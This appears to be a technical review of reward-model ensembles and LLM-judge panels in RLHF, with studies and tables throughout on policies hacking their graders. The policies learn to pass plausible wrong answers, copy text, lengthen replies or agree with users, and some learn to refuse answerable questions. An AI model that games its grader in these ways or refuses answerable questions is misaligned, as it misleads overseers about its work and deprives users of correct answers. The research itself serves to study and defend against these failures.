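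In the example, a pretrain ensemble still fails if every pretraining run makes $a$ larger than $b$, because all its members then overrate confident errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' runs used different samples of C4, all drawn from the same distribution of web pages. Anything in those pages that makes one feature easier to learn than another would tend to affect every run. Reward models pretrained on data from different sources might therefore share fewer errors than reward models that differ only in their seeds, but the experiment did not vary the source of the data.

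### What reward models inherit from their base models

Later work supports the idea that a base model leaves lasting traces in a reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in how much the models' rankings differed. One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

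*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 54 prompts and to lists of words that psychologists had coded. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships. The original pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any instruction tuning or reward training.

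They then trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with other amounts of data, the gap became small only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs.

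Larger models don't necessarily inherit less from pretraining. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of up to 70 billion parameters, the difference in how they treated "Love" and "Freedom" mostly grew with size. This doesn't contradict the trend in the T5 results, because Llama and Gemma differ in training text, architecture and tokenizer as well as random seed, and the comparison can't separate these causes. The question of what the greatest thing is also has no correct answer, so the study shows inherited differences in values without showing that either model is wrong.

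In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for verifiable errors. Three shared a training procedure but had different base models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it expressed doubt. All five also often rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. The table shows how often.

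| Reward model | Base model | Rewarded agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3, 8 billion | 24% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31% |
| Skywork | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa | 63% |

For this error, the choice of base model seems to have mattered less than the rest of the training. The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters had similar rates despite their different bases, while the two reward models built on Llama 3.1 had very different rates. Each rate covers only one model, so the rates don't show how often all five would reward the same wrong answer.

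Length bias differed between models. The older DeBERTa model scored long correct answers above short ones, while several newer models penalized length, sometimes enough that they ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to attempts to remove the usual bias towards length. Averaging the old and new models would cancel some of their length errors, but it wouldn't remove their shared bias towards agreement and certainty.

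### Different model families instead of different seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues had to pretrain 15 models, which they released for others to use. Few developers could afford to pretrain that many large models. A cheaper option is to build each ensemble member on a different openly available model, since other organizations have already paid for the pretraining.

Developers often do the opposite to save money. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Each member trains only its own final layer, about 2,000 parameters, and the ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 90. In the example above, this would mean that $a$ and $b$ can't change.

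*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, also builds each estimate on one pretrained model. It found that that model's size and earlier training mattered most, and that no method was consistently best. But it measured accuracy and calibration on a fixed benchmark, without optimizing anything against the reward models.

Picking the best reward models from a public ranking does not guarantee variety either. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), about half of the top 30 models in one such ranking in December 2024 used a Llama 3 base. Replacing Llama with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%, so accuracy alone would have been a reason to try other model families.

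Mixing model families can improve an ensemble's accuracy on fixed benchmarks. *BaseReward* (2025) started with an ensemble of reward models built on two different models that handle both images and text. Adding a third reward model, based on Qwen3 and trained only on text, raised accuracy on text from 80.7% to 82.7%. The third model's specialization in text may explain some of the gain.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* provides a harder test because it trained a policy against the ensemble. The ensemble averaged the verdicts of language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so separate pretraining by four different organizations did not prevent overoptimization. However, the evaluators were prompted language models, and the Qwen member was the policy itself, so the result may not carry over to an ensemble of separate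 reward models. The paper also did not include a matching ensemble from a single family, so we can't tell whether the variety delayed the decline.

Afrin and Shihab included three model families in one of their audits, but both of their two-member panels used only DeBERTa models, so they draw no conclusion about whether mixing families helps. A direct test would train reward models on the same preferences, vary either the seed or the family of the base model, and optimize policies against both kinds of ensemble.

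Such a test would also have to account for a possible drawback of mixing families. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can give much worse results when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. They tested single reward models, and an ensemble might be less affected. But in an ensemble with one member per family, at most one member can share the policy's lineage. Separately seeded pretraining runs of the policy's own base model would avoid this problem, but would require pretraining that model several times.

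## Reward hacks that every member of the ensemble rewarded

Even separately pretrained reward models learn from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues picked out five ways that policies trained against such models had drifted far from their starting point.

The researchers tracked each shift through reinforcement learning. For every task, they trained one policy against the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models, and other policies against individual members of the ensemble. They then computed a simple statistic on the policies' outputs for validation prompts.

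| Task | Statistic | Change during training | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Share of replies with a list, found by pattern matching | Rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length in characters | Doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Longest text in common with the post, in characters | Doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
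| Factual news summaries | Length | Fell rapidly | No preference data |
| Factual news summaries | Frequency of numbers | Fell rapidly | No preference data |

Each time, the policy trained against the ensemble shifted in the same direction as the policies trained against its members. Lists were the least uniform case, because the policies trained against only three of the five members reached about 50%. The other two members might have blocked the shift under the minimum rule, but we can't be sure, because their policies may never have learned that lists scored well and the researchers traced these shifts only for the mean.

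It is also uncertain how much harm the longer summaries did. The policy whose summaries doubled in length earned the larger T5 evaluator's highest score for any ensemble of that size. Either longer summaries were better, at least up to a point, or the evaluator also rewarded length itself.

The news summaries show that a shared hack can occur without a wrong score. The reward models estimated whether the article supported the summary. If an article supports each claim with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it supports all of five claims only 77% of the time. The reward models were probably right that short summaries without numbers contain fewer errors. Their scores did not measure how informative a summary was, and adding more models trained for the same goal would not fix that.

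### How a slight preference becomes a large shift

In the Reddit data, people slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more. A reward model can fit the preference for length by giving longer summaries higher scores. The data only show how preference changes with length within the range they cover, but a policy can write much longer summaries, and the score may keep rising.

A small example shows why an ensemble may not help. Let $f$ measure how much longer a summary is than average, with almost all the data between −1 and 1. Suppose its true quality is

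$$q(f) = f - \frac{f^2}{8},$$

which peaks at $f = 4$. Within the data this curve is close to a straight line with a slope of 1. Five reward models fit it with straight lines whose slopes are 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10.

| $f$ | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.96 |
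| 10 | −2.50 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 9.29 | 9.75 |

Disagreement grows with length in this example, but too slowly to stop the policy at the right length. The standard deviation is always 7% of the mean, so the score still rises after subtracting it. The minimum rule follows the flattest of the five lines, which also rises. The variance grows with $f^2$, so subtracting half of it would eventually stop the policy, but only at $f = 200$. Stopping it at the true peak would take a penalty weight fifty times as large, which would also penalize harmless disagreement about other features. Real reward models' scores are not linear in length and may level off, but nothing in the data makes them start falling at the right length.

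This account explains lists less well. They were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so when only one of two replies contained a list, people chose it about half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues don't explain why the reward models favoured lists anyway. The models may have learned to reward something that often comes with a list, such as several suggestions instead of one. Or replies with lists may have been slightly worse in other ways, and were chosen half the time only because the list itself helped. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked the data for an overall preference for lists would have found none.

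### Why disagreement gives no warning

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work finding that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. A reward model's decision boundary consists of the comparisons where it scores both responses equally. In the example, the members with the flattest and steepest slopes give probabilities of 71% and 75%, respectively, that people prefer a summary at $f = 1$ to one of average length. At $f = 10$, a length that the data never contained, both probabilities are above 99.9%, so the ensemble shows almost no disagreement or uncertainty.

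Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, produced the same effect with points on a plane. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to separate two groups of points, then tested it on a third group far from both. The ensemble gave the third group low uncertainty because that group lay far from the boundary between the first two. A standard final layer computes confidence from the distance to the boundary, not from the distance to the training data.

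As a remedy, Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that explicitly represent how far outputs have moved from the preference data. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if some measure $u$ of its uncertainty depends on an input $x$ through

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x)\big), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the training data, $v$ is a monotonic function (here an increasing one) and the distance reflects meaningful differences, such as differences in what two sentences mean.

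The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes a network in two places. It replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises as an input's internal representation moves away from those of the training examples. It also limits the weights of the earlier layers so that inputs that are far apart keep distant representations. Without the second change, the network could give a very unusual input the same representation as an ordinary one.

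On real text, SNGP's advantage over an ensemble was smaller than the points on a plane might suggest. In detecting requests that a chatbot was not built to handle, SNGP scored 0.880 out of 1, compared with 0.862 for an ensemble of ten networks, and took about a fifth of the time. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that SNGP does not capture uncertainty between distinct solutions that fit the training data. A pretrain ensemble measures some of that uncertainty, so the two methods could complement each other.

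Measuring distance from the preference data would probably help more with some of the five hacks than with others. A summary twice the usual length is unusual in itself, but one reply in twelve in the preference data had a list, so a measure that looks at replies one at a time could fail to flag a policy that uses lists half the time. A KL penalty would hardly discourage the shift either. If the starting policy used lists 8% of the time, raising that to 50% without changing anything else would add only 0.61 nats of KL divergence.

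### Tests of distance-based methods on reward models

Researchers have since tried SNGP and related methods on reward models, but they haven't repeated the measurements of the five shifts. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added SNGP to an 8-billion-parameter model that compares two replies. The model's uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks than on data like its training data, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose.

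On a set of hard comparisons that test whether an attractive style misleads a model, the model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues sent the 44% of all the benchmark's comparisons with the highest uncertainty to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger LLM judge. Accuracy on the hard ones rose to 65.3%, compared with 59.1% when the same number were sent at random. Uncertainty therefore identified some of the errors caused by style, but many remained. When they used the method to train a policy, sending about 18% of comparisons to the judge, its win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% with random selection.

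Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalized distance directly during reinforcement learning. They first trained a reward model to compress each reply into a representation $s$ that keeps mainly what helps to predict preferences. The penalty is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)},$$

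where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's replies. It measures how unusual a reply is, allowing for how much ordinary replies vary in each direction. Replies that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking, for example because they were repetitive or excessively cautious, lay much further out than other replies.

With Llama 2 as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the full method beat an ensemble that used the minimum rule on 38.1% of general instructions and lost on 21.8%. Much of that advantage came from the new reward model. On the same instructions, the new reward model with the distance penalty beat the version without it 28.6% of the time and lost 27.6% of the time. The penalty helped more on prompts that test harmlessness, with 39.2% wins and 16.3% losses. Miao and colleagues also found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably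 indicate hacking, so a developer can't simply add the penalty to any existing reward model.

A third approach measures unfamiliarity instead of distance. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal representation of typical replies. Because the network makes larger errors on unusual replies, they subtracted those errors from the reward in best-of-n sampling. With 512 candidates on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% for the reward model alone.

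On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the reward model alone was right 1.7% of the time, and combining it with the penalty raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar reply gave 22.1%. The penalty helped there mainly because the reward was so misleading. Some of the benefit may also have come from formatting, since the hacked reply in Yu and colleagues' example had both a wrong answer and the wrong format.

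In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained more conservatively produced replies closer to the average of the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more about those replies. The paper suggests that low variety among the replies partly explains this. Distance from a single average is a crude measure, but the result suggests that closeness to the training data does not by itself make a reward reliable.

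### Which hacks fool many current reward models

Newer reward models that differ in more than their seeds also share weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from several developers, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on 13 kinds of hack. Each test pairs a good reply with a flawed one. Five of the kinds come from an existing benchmark. For the other eight, which concern law and compliance, GPT-5-mini planted one flaw in a good answer while keeping its length almost the same, so a simple preference for length can't explain most of the failures.

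The table gives the share of pairs on which the models scored the good reply higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Flaw in the hacked reply | Worst model | Best model | Models below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits part of a legal test | 46% | 79% | 7 of 8 |
| Answers a similar but different question | 45% | 90% | 5 |
| Follows an altered instruction | 43% | 96% | 5 |
| Engaging text, written by hand to mislead | 43% | 87% | 5 |
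| Removes appropriate caveats | 21% | 77% | 4 |
| States factual errors confidently | 62% | 81% | 4 |
| Adds irrelevant citations | 46% | 96% | 3 |
| Cites made-up sources | 34% | 98% | 2 |
| Adds legal jargon | 61% | 87% | 2 |
| Slants reasoning towards the user's wishes | 51% | 99% | 1 |
| Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 64% | 99% | 1 |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 87% | 100% | 0 |
| Contains naturally occurring subtle errors | 88% | 95% | 0 |

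An ensemble is most likely to catch hacks that only a few of its models reward. Two models usually preferred answers with made-up sources, but the other six chose the good answer at least 84% of the time. Omitting part of a legal test is more worrying because seven of the eight models often failed to penalize it. The flawed answer reads like the complete one and reaches the same conclusion, so detecting the omission requires knowledge of the full test.

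These rates don't show how often all eight models chose the flawed answer on the same pair. The best model chose it on 15 of the 70 pairs with a missing legal element, so the number of those pairs that fooled all eight could be anything from 0 to 15. The researchers also did not optimize a policy against the models, which might have revealed flaws that nobody thought to plant.

Greater size helps but doesn't solve the problem. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9% over all the pairs, ten points more than the 1.8-billion-parameter model from the same family. On missing legal elements, it chose the good answer just 61% of the time. Two smaller Skywork models had higher averages, with 82.8% at 3 billion parameters and 84.1% at 8 billion. Another 8-billion-parameter model, built on a closely related Llama base, averaged only 71.8%, so the preference data and training method probably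 matter a lot too.

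## Training against panels of language-model judges

*HARVE* used fixed pairs of replies, but two 2026 studies trained policies against panels of LLM judges. Both used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count the panels' mistakes. In Zhou's study, a panel accepted more and more wrong answers to school mathematics problems. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used factual questions. Its panel rejected right answers on one subject, and the policies stopped giving those answers.

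### Self-play with a hidden answer check

In Zhou's basic experiment, one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, both answers and judges. It writes four answers to each of 128 grade-school problems. As judge, it then receives each problem with one answer and a short explanation, but not the correct answer, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a pass. When a problem has both passing and failing answers, DPO trains the policy to prefer a passing answer to a failing one. Each run has two such rounds.

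A separate program checks the policy's final answers to 1,319 other problems against the correct whole-number answers, which neither the policy nor the judge ever sees.

Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. This means that by the end the judge was accepting at least nine in ten wrong answers.

Zhou repeated the training with the answer check in place of the judge. The pass rate did not inflate, so the earlier inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO. Accuracy rose by only 3 points even with this perfect grader, so the policy's flat accuracy under the judge is weak evidence that the judge did harm. The growing share of wrong answers that the judge passed is much stronger evidence.

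### Judges that took no part in training

Zhou then showed the policy's answers to judges from other model families. In the least affected of the three runs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the policy's own family, accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training.

Under the minimum rule, a panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, averaged over the three runs. In the least affected run, the panel accepted 55% after training, two points below Llama alone. The Qwen and Gemma judges caught almost none of the errors that Llama missed.

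After training, all three judges accepted the policy's wrong answers in 255 cases where they had not all accepted its answer before. In 117 of those cases, none of them had. The policy received feedback only from the Qwen judge, but it learned to write wrong answers that the other two also accepted.

### Training on the minimum of three judges

Zhou then used the panel's verdict under the minimum rule as the reward in three more runs. The second row of the table follows from the first and third.

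| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that all three judges accept | 41% | 73% |
| Right answers that all three judges accept | 77% | 79% |
| Discrimination of the panel | 0.357 | 0.061 |
| Wrong answers that a held-out judge accepts | 56% | 85% |

The policy's accuracy did not change. After training, the panel accepted about as many right answers as before, but it accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If 20% of the policy's answers are right, as in the basic experiment, an answer that passes the panel is right 32% of the time before training and 21% of the time afterwards.

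Training on the Qwen judge alone raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers by 21 points, while training on the whole panel raised it by 32. The panel was thus a worse check when all three judges supplied the reward than when only the Qwen judge did. Zhou's result on combination rules implies that no other voting threshold would have caught the wrong answers that all three judges accept.

The held-out judge was Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members. Its errors show that the policy had learned to exploit more than the quirks of the three panel models, but a judge from an unrelated family might not have failed as badly.

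This panel was also lenient from the start, accepting 41% of wrong answers before any training, compared with about 1% in the earlier example of three evaluators. At 20% accuracy, about two-thirds of the answers that passed it would have been wrong, so the policy had plenty of errors to copy. The experiment shows that the minimum rule can't make up for a very large joint blind spot, but it did not test whether training would find a small one.

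### How far the result extends

The single-judge effect appeared at every model size Zhou tried. In the next table, each model judged its own answers, and Zhou checked 128 problems per run.

| Size of policy and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Judge's pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18% | 16% | 79% |
| 4 billion | 31% | 30% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 32% | 33% | 95% |
| 14 billion | 42% | 39% | 92% |

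The accuracies are low because Zhou switched off the policies' reasoning mode and prompted them for only a final answer and a short trace. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the problems. The judge's pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap can reach 80 points at 20% accuracy but only 7 points at 93%. Consistent with this, Zhou found little gap in settings where accuracy was high.

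The effect also occurs when policies write out their reasoning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) let policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters write out their solutions and trained them with GRPO, each against a single judge. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, but the judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Under a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training on the known answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so training against the judges missed an available gain. Training on the known answers did not clearly improve the smaller policy's accuracy either.

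Wang also found that better judges were harder to exploit. At the start, each judge's threshold let it accept 80% of right answers. The best judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at the start and 47% to 54% late in training. The others ended up accepting 76% to 99% of wrong answers. One wrong answer that the best judge accepted is correct until its last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 pictures and gets 31 instead of 41.

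Training doesn't always exploit a judge's weakness. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed flat or fell slightly in the other two. In those three runs, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and the answers became longer. A developer who saw only one of the other two runs would have concluded that the judge was safe.

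Zhou also reproduced the effect on code without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself, while hidden tests determined which ones worked. Picking the judge's favourite among the 16 raised the share of programs the judge passed from about 47% to 88%, but the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Three judges, two from the Qwen family and one Gemma model, unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. A panel would therefore have started with shared errors, though Zhou did not use one to select programs.

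Much stronger models can fail in the same way. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write small Python programs in 12 rounds of eight programs, with each round building on the two best programs so far. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could use and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On a task of merging overlapping ranges of numbers, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge described the faulty line accurately and cited it as a reason for full marks. On two of the other three tasks, the programs were correct from the first round, so nothing went wrong.

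When Gozel replaced the judge with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, only 4 of 96 programs on the same task scored highly but failed. When asked to write the program, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one of three. Gozel didn't combine the two judges, but a difference like this could make a panel work. A developer who chose the most capable model overall would have missed it.

### Panels that improved a policy

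Training on judges' verdicts can also improve a policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training with one evaluator first raised a Qwen model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching training on the known answers. The four-evaluator panel in the same experiment also improved accuracy before it collapsed. Zhou's policies had much less to gain, as the run with the answer check shows, so there was little improvement to offset the errors.

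In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against pairs of judges that scored its answers using written criteria. Training on the simple average of two judges' scores gave 0.307 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. That was worse than training on the better judge alone, which gave 0.338, but better than training on the other, which gave 0.296.

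One method trains a model against two language-model judges, giving more weight to a judge that is confident in its score and ignoring answers on which the two strongly disagree. The resulting model scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for training with the best single judge. However, GPT-4o-mini was both one of the training judges and the benchmark's grader, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. On science questions with known answers, the scores were 41.2% with the method and 40.6% with the best single judge, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 100. The method can't catch errors that both judges make.

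### When a panel rejects right answers

Yue and Vance trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" gets 0.5. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only if the judge is more likely than not to accept the answer. They used GRPO with a KL penalty and 750 training questions.

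The judges were roughly the same size as the policies, and each estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With a threshold of 50%, they accepted many wrong answers, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

A judge that strict must reject many right answers. If a share $\rho$ of the answers are right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it rejects at least

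$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones, even if it never accepts a wrong one. About 83% of Llama's answers to the training questions on popular subjects were right, so at $A = 0.35$ the judge must reject at least 58% of them. What the policy learns then depends on which right answers the judge rejects.

Judges from four developers largely rejected the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 17% to 29% when the first judge accepted it. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

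Capitals of states that no longer exist were a common target. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because its threshold was 98%. Such rejections don't necessarily reflect a lack of knowledge, since on another set of questions this judge could correctly answer most of the ones where it had rejected a right answer.

Yue and Vance tested what the policies had learned with new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and Qwen knew 149. The training questions included twelve about former-state capitals that the policies answered correctly. The table shows how many of those twelve answers each grader rejected. It also shows how many unseen capitals the policies knew before training but answered with "I don't know" afterward.

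| Grader | Rejected of 12, Llama | Rejected of 12, Qwen | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| OLMo judge | 9 | 8 | 89% | 53% |
| Gemma judge | 8 | 7 | 91% | 56% |
| Mistral judge | 10 | 10 | 94% | 64% |
| Qwen judge | 11 | 12 | 98% | 82% |
| Majority vote of five judges | 10 | 11 | 95% | 85% |

The panel consisted of these four judges and IBM's Granite, and it accepted an answer if at least three judges did. The researchers adjusted the judges' thresholds so that the panel, like each single judge, accepted 35% of answers. The panel did no better than its members at keeping former-state capitals, and for the Qwen policy it did slightly worse than the worst of them. Both policies still answered most of the present-day capitals they knew. Those trained against the panel refused 4% (Llama) and 14% (Qwen).

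A developer who checked the panel beforehand would probably have chosen it over a single judge, because it was better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the Qwen policy's answers, the panel scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 90% to 94% for single judges. On Llama's answers, the panel did so 90% of the time, compared with 82% to 87% for single judges. But the panel still had the blind spot that its members shared.

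Some of the refusals came from strictness alone. When the researchers replaced the judges with the answer key plus random rejections, and compared policies that abstained equally often, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. But those policies distinguished former from present-day states much less sharply than the policies trained against the judges did.

The panel's extra accuracy could have helped if the developer had used it to make the panel more lenient. Yue and Vance also describe a looser panel that accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did when they accepted half of all answers. It rejected only two (Qwen) and four (Llama) of the twelve capitals, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train with this panel, but it might have preserved most of the category for Qwen, since policies trained against single judges that rejected at most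 two of the twelve had lost no more than 12% of it. At any given thresholds, the minimum rule would be stricter than a majority vote, since it rejects every answer that a majority rejects and some others.

### Changing only twelve verdicts

The judges rejected many other right answers, so the table alone can't show that the twelve capitals caused the loss. Yue and Vance therefore built a grader that didn't use a live judge. It copied the Mistral judge's rejections of right answers on the training questions, except on the twelve capitals, where Yue and Vance set the verdicts by hand. They trained each policy twice at each setting.

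| Of the 12 capitals, the grader rejects | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four verdicts among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama lose most of its correct answers in a subject where it had done well. Results varied between runs, and one of the two Llama runs with no rejections still lost 54% of the capitals. But every run with all twelve rejected lost more than any run with none.

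That grader was strict, like the Mistral judge it copied. The researchers repeated the test with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, which is closer to what a developer might choose. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when this grader accepted all twelve training answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve.

The policies had learned a rule about a kind of question and applied it more broadly than the judges did. At the strict threshold, Llama refused to give 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", the policies trained on the five-judge panel still gave the right capital for 93% (Llama) and 82% (Qwen) of the questions they had refused.

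The problem extended beyond former states. In a fresh set of questions, policies trained on the strict single judges refused many of the form "In what country is X?", even though they had answered these almost perfectly before training. Llama refused 83% of them, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training on the answer key. For Qwen the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%.

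### Why accuracy and abstention rates hid the loss

Llama knew only 11 former-state capitals among the 750 questions in the ordinary test. Refusing all of them would raise its abstention rate by 1.5 points, an increase that is easy to miss and that a small change elsewhere can cancel. In the test with the lenient grader, Llama abstained on 8% of questions when the grader accepted the twelve capitals and on 6% when it rejected them, even though it had stopped answering questions about former-state capitals.

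Measured by the answer key, the average reward was only 2.6 points lower when the grader rejected the twelve. The worst of the three runs without the rejections scored 72.0, barely above the 71.9 scored by the best of the three runs with them. A developer could not tell from these figures which subject had disappeared.

Larger differences can also cancel out in the total. Across three datasets, policies trained on strict judges refused 25.5 questions they could have answered correctly per 100 asked, while policies trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate. The strict judges changed which questions the policies refused but had little effect on how many. Yue and Vance recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question. Before training, a developer can also check which kinds of answer the untrained policy gives consistently but the judge rejects.

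The study covers short factual answers from policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the panel result rests on four runs per policy. The researchers also looked for a similar pattern in judges' scores on harmless and harmful open-ended requests. The judges' rejections of harmless replies did not cluster in particular categories, so the researchers did not train policies on these requests. It is unknown whether panels cause such losses in longer conversations.

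### Which errors reach new questions

Yue and Vance also examined wrong answers that the judges accepted, and their results appear to conflict with Zhou's. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the policies had mostly memorized individual wrong answers that didn't help on other questions. Zhou's policy, by contrast, fooled the judges on problems it had never trained on.

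The difference probably comes from what a policy can reuse across questions. The answer "Edirne" fits few questions, but a plausible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer to almost any mathematics problem. Yue and Vance saw such reuse with a grader they built that often accepted wrong answers of five words or more. About two-thirds of the grader's effect on the training questions carried over to new ones.

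Errors that all the judges shared also carried over to new questions more than those of a single judge. For wrong answers that one judge accepted but the others tended to reject, 9% of the effect carried over. The figure was 26% when the comparison included wrong answers that every judge accepted. The form of the answer and the kind of question explained half to two-thirds of the shared part. A panel would filter out much of what only one judge accepts, which is the part that carries over least.

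### The policy's own vote as a grader

If a policy learns its judges' uncertainty about whole subjects, a grader without that uncertainty might work better. Yue and Vance tried a grader that uses no judge and no labels. Before training, the policy answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, the shared answer becomes the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward.

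Across two policies and three datasets, this grader did almost as well as the real answer key, scoring an average of 0.2 points lower out of 100 on new questions (95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). Llama refused to give 11% of the former-state capitals it had known and Qwen 9%, far fewer than under the five-judge panel. Part of this advantage comes from leniency, since refusals rose to 59% for Llama and 24% for Qwen when the rule required all 32 answers to agree.

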